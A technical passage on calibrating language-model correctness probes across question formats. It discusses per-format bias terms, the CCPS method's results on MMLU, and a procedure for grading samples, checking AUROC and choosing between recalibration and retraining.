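Hayes and colleagues trained Pinocchio on multiple-choice, open-ended and two-way questions. When they left some benchmarks out of training, AUROC on those benchmarks was only 0.002 lower on average. But leaving out a benchmark doesn't remove its whole format from training. Even on new questions from the benchmarks it was trained on, Pinocchio had an ECE of 0.107.

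Training a correctness probe on a mix of formats makes its average score match the average accuracy over the whole mix, but does not ensure a match within each format. Its scores could average 0.10 too high on open-ended questions and 0.10 too low on an equal number of multiple-choice questions.

Giving each format f its own constant solves this on the training data:

p = σ(w·h + b_f)

Each constant makes the average score in its format equal the accuracy in that format, just as b does for the whole training set. The format is normally known when the probe is used, so choosing the right constant takes no extra work, but fitting the constants requires graded answers from every format.

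### Training separately for each format

Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of two formats. Their method, CCPS, keeps the language model frozen and tests how easily its choice of each answer token changes. It pushes the last layer's hidden state in the direction that makes the chosen token less likely, in five steps of increasing size. It then computes 75 features for each token, such as the size of the push needed to make another token the most likely. A small neural network turns the features into a probability that the answer is correct.

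The multiple-choice network reads the features of a single token, the answer letter, while the open-ended network reads a sequence of tokens, so the two are not interchangeable. The researchers trained each network on about 18,500 answers in its own format, drawn from the 16 datasets that Kapoor and colleagues list. They then tested each on MMLU in that format, and also tested the multiple-choice network on the harder MMLU-Pro. These results don't show how well either network works on the other's format.

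| Model | Accuracy, with options → open-ended | ECE of CCPS, with options → open-ended | AUROC of CCPS, with options → open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.4% → 30.1% | 0.065 → 0.080 | 0.77 → 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 77.6% → 45.5% | 0.063 → 0.067 | 0.82 → 0.67 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 80.0% → 45.1% | 0.058 → 0.068 | 0.83 → 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.8% → 48.5% | 0.063 → 0.087 | 0.83 → 0.66 |

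Accuracy was 32 to 35 points lower without options, but the ECE was at most 0.024 higher. Training in the matching format therefore gave fairly good calibration in both formats, even on questions from datasets not used for training. The true calibration error may be lower than the reported ECEs. The researchers averaged results over MMLU's 57 subjects, half of which have 173 questions or fewer, so sampling noise could account for much of the measured error.

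Ranking was clearly worse on open-ended questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the Brier score was 0.202, barely better than the 0.210 from always predicting the model's overall accuracy. Even a calibrated classifier can therefore be of little help in choosing which answers to check.

CCPS usually beat the LoRA-with-prompt method of Kapoor and colleagues, which Khanmohammadi and colleagues retrained on the same models. On multiple-choice MMLU, the LoRA method had an ECE of 0.08 to 0.12 for three of the models but 0.45 for Qwen2.5-32B, where its AUROC was also close to chance. That could be one failed training run, but it is a reason to test an estimator on graded answers even after training it in the right format.

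### A procedure for a new format

The first step is to decide what the probability refers to and which token position the probe reads. For true/false questions, the probability can refer to "the proposed answer is true" or "the model's verdict is right". For open-ended questions, it depends on the grading rule, which should be the same for fitting and testing. When Kim and Kang required an exact match with a reference answer, accuracy on TruthfulQA was only 2 to 5%, so a probe recalibrated under that rule would give almost every answer a score near 0. Changing the label or the token position later means starting again.

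The next step is to grade a random sample of answers in the new format. About 400 answers is a reasonable start if the aim is to correct average accuracy to within 5 percentage points. The sample should come from the questions the probe will score and include unusual replies that are hard to grade.

The next step is to compute AUROC on that sample, without mixing in answers from the old format. With 400 graded answers, about half of them correct, an AUROC of 0.75 has a margin of error of about 0.05.

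| AUROC in the new format | Likely problem | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| About the same as before | Constant shift or change in spread | Recalibrate |
| Lower, but clearly above 0.5 | Partly wrong direction, more lucky guesses or noisier grading | Compare with a probe trained in the new format |
| About 0.5 | The scores contain little information about correctness | Retrain |
| Clearly below 0.5 | Reversed direction or reversed labels | Check the labels, then retrain |

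The comparison in the second row matters because lucky guesses alone can lower AUROC. If a probe trained in the new format does no better than the old one, retraining won't help and rescaling the old probe is enough. If it does much better, the old probe's direction caused the drop. For example, a change of writing style lowered the AUROC of Mishra and colleagues' medical probes by 0.095 on average, and rescaling could not have reversed that.

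Recalibration is worth trying first when a probe still ranks answers well but its scores are far too low, as in the move from trivia to MATH-500 in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. Platt scaling is a sensible default because it can correct both a shift and a change in the spread of scores by fitting only two numbers. Isotonic regression is worth comparing when there are enough graded answers to test both. Researchers can divide the sample into five parts and score each part with a correction fitted on the other four, so that no correction is tested on the answers used to fit it.

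If the direction is wrong, the probe needs to be retrained on data from the new format. Srey and colleagues suggest starting with probes trained on existing benchmarks and adapting them with labels from the new setting. Retraining is more likely to be needed if the subject also changes. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes worked reasonably well on new datasets within a domain, especially mathematics, but not consistently in a new domain.

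The baseline for either repair is the Brier score from always predicting the new format's average accuracy. If the repaired probe's Brier score is no lower, its probabilities are no more useful than that average.
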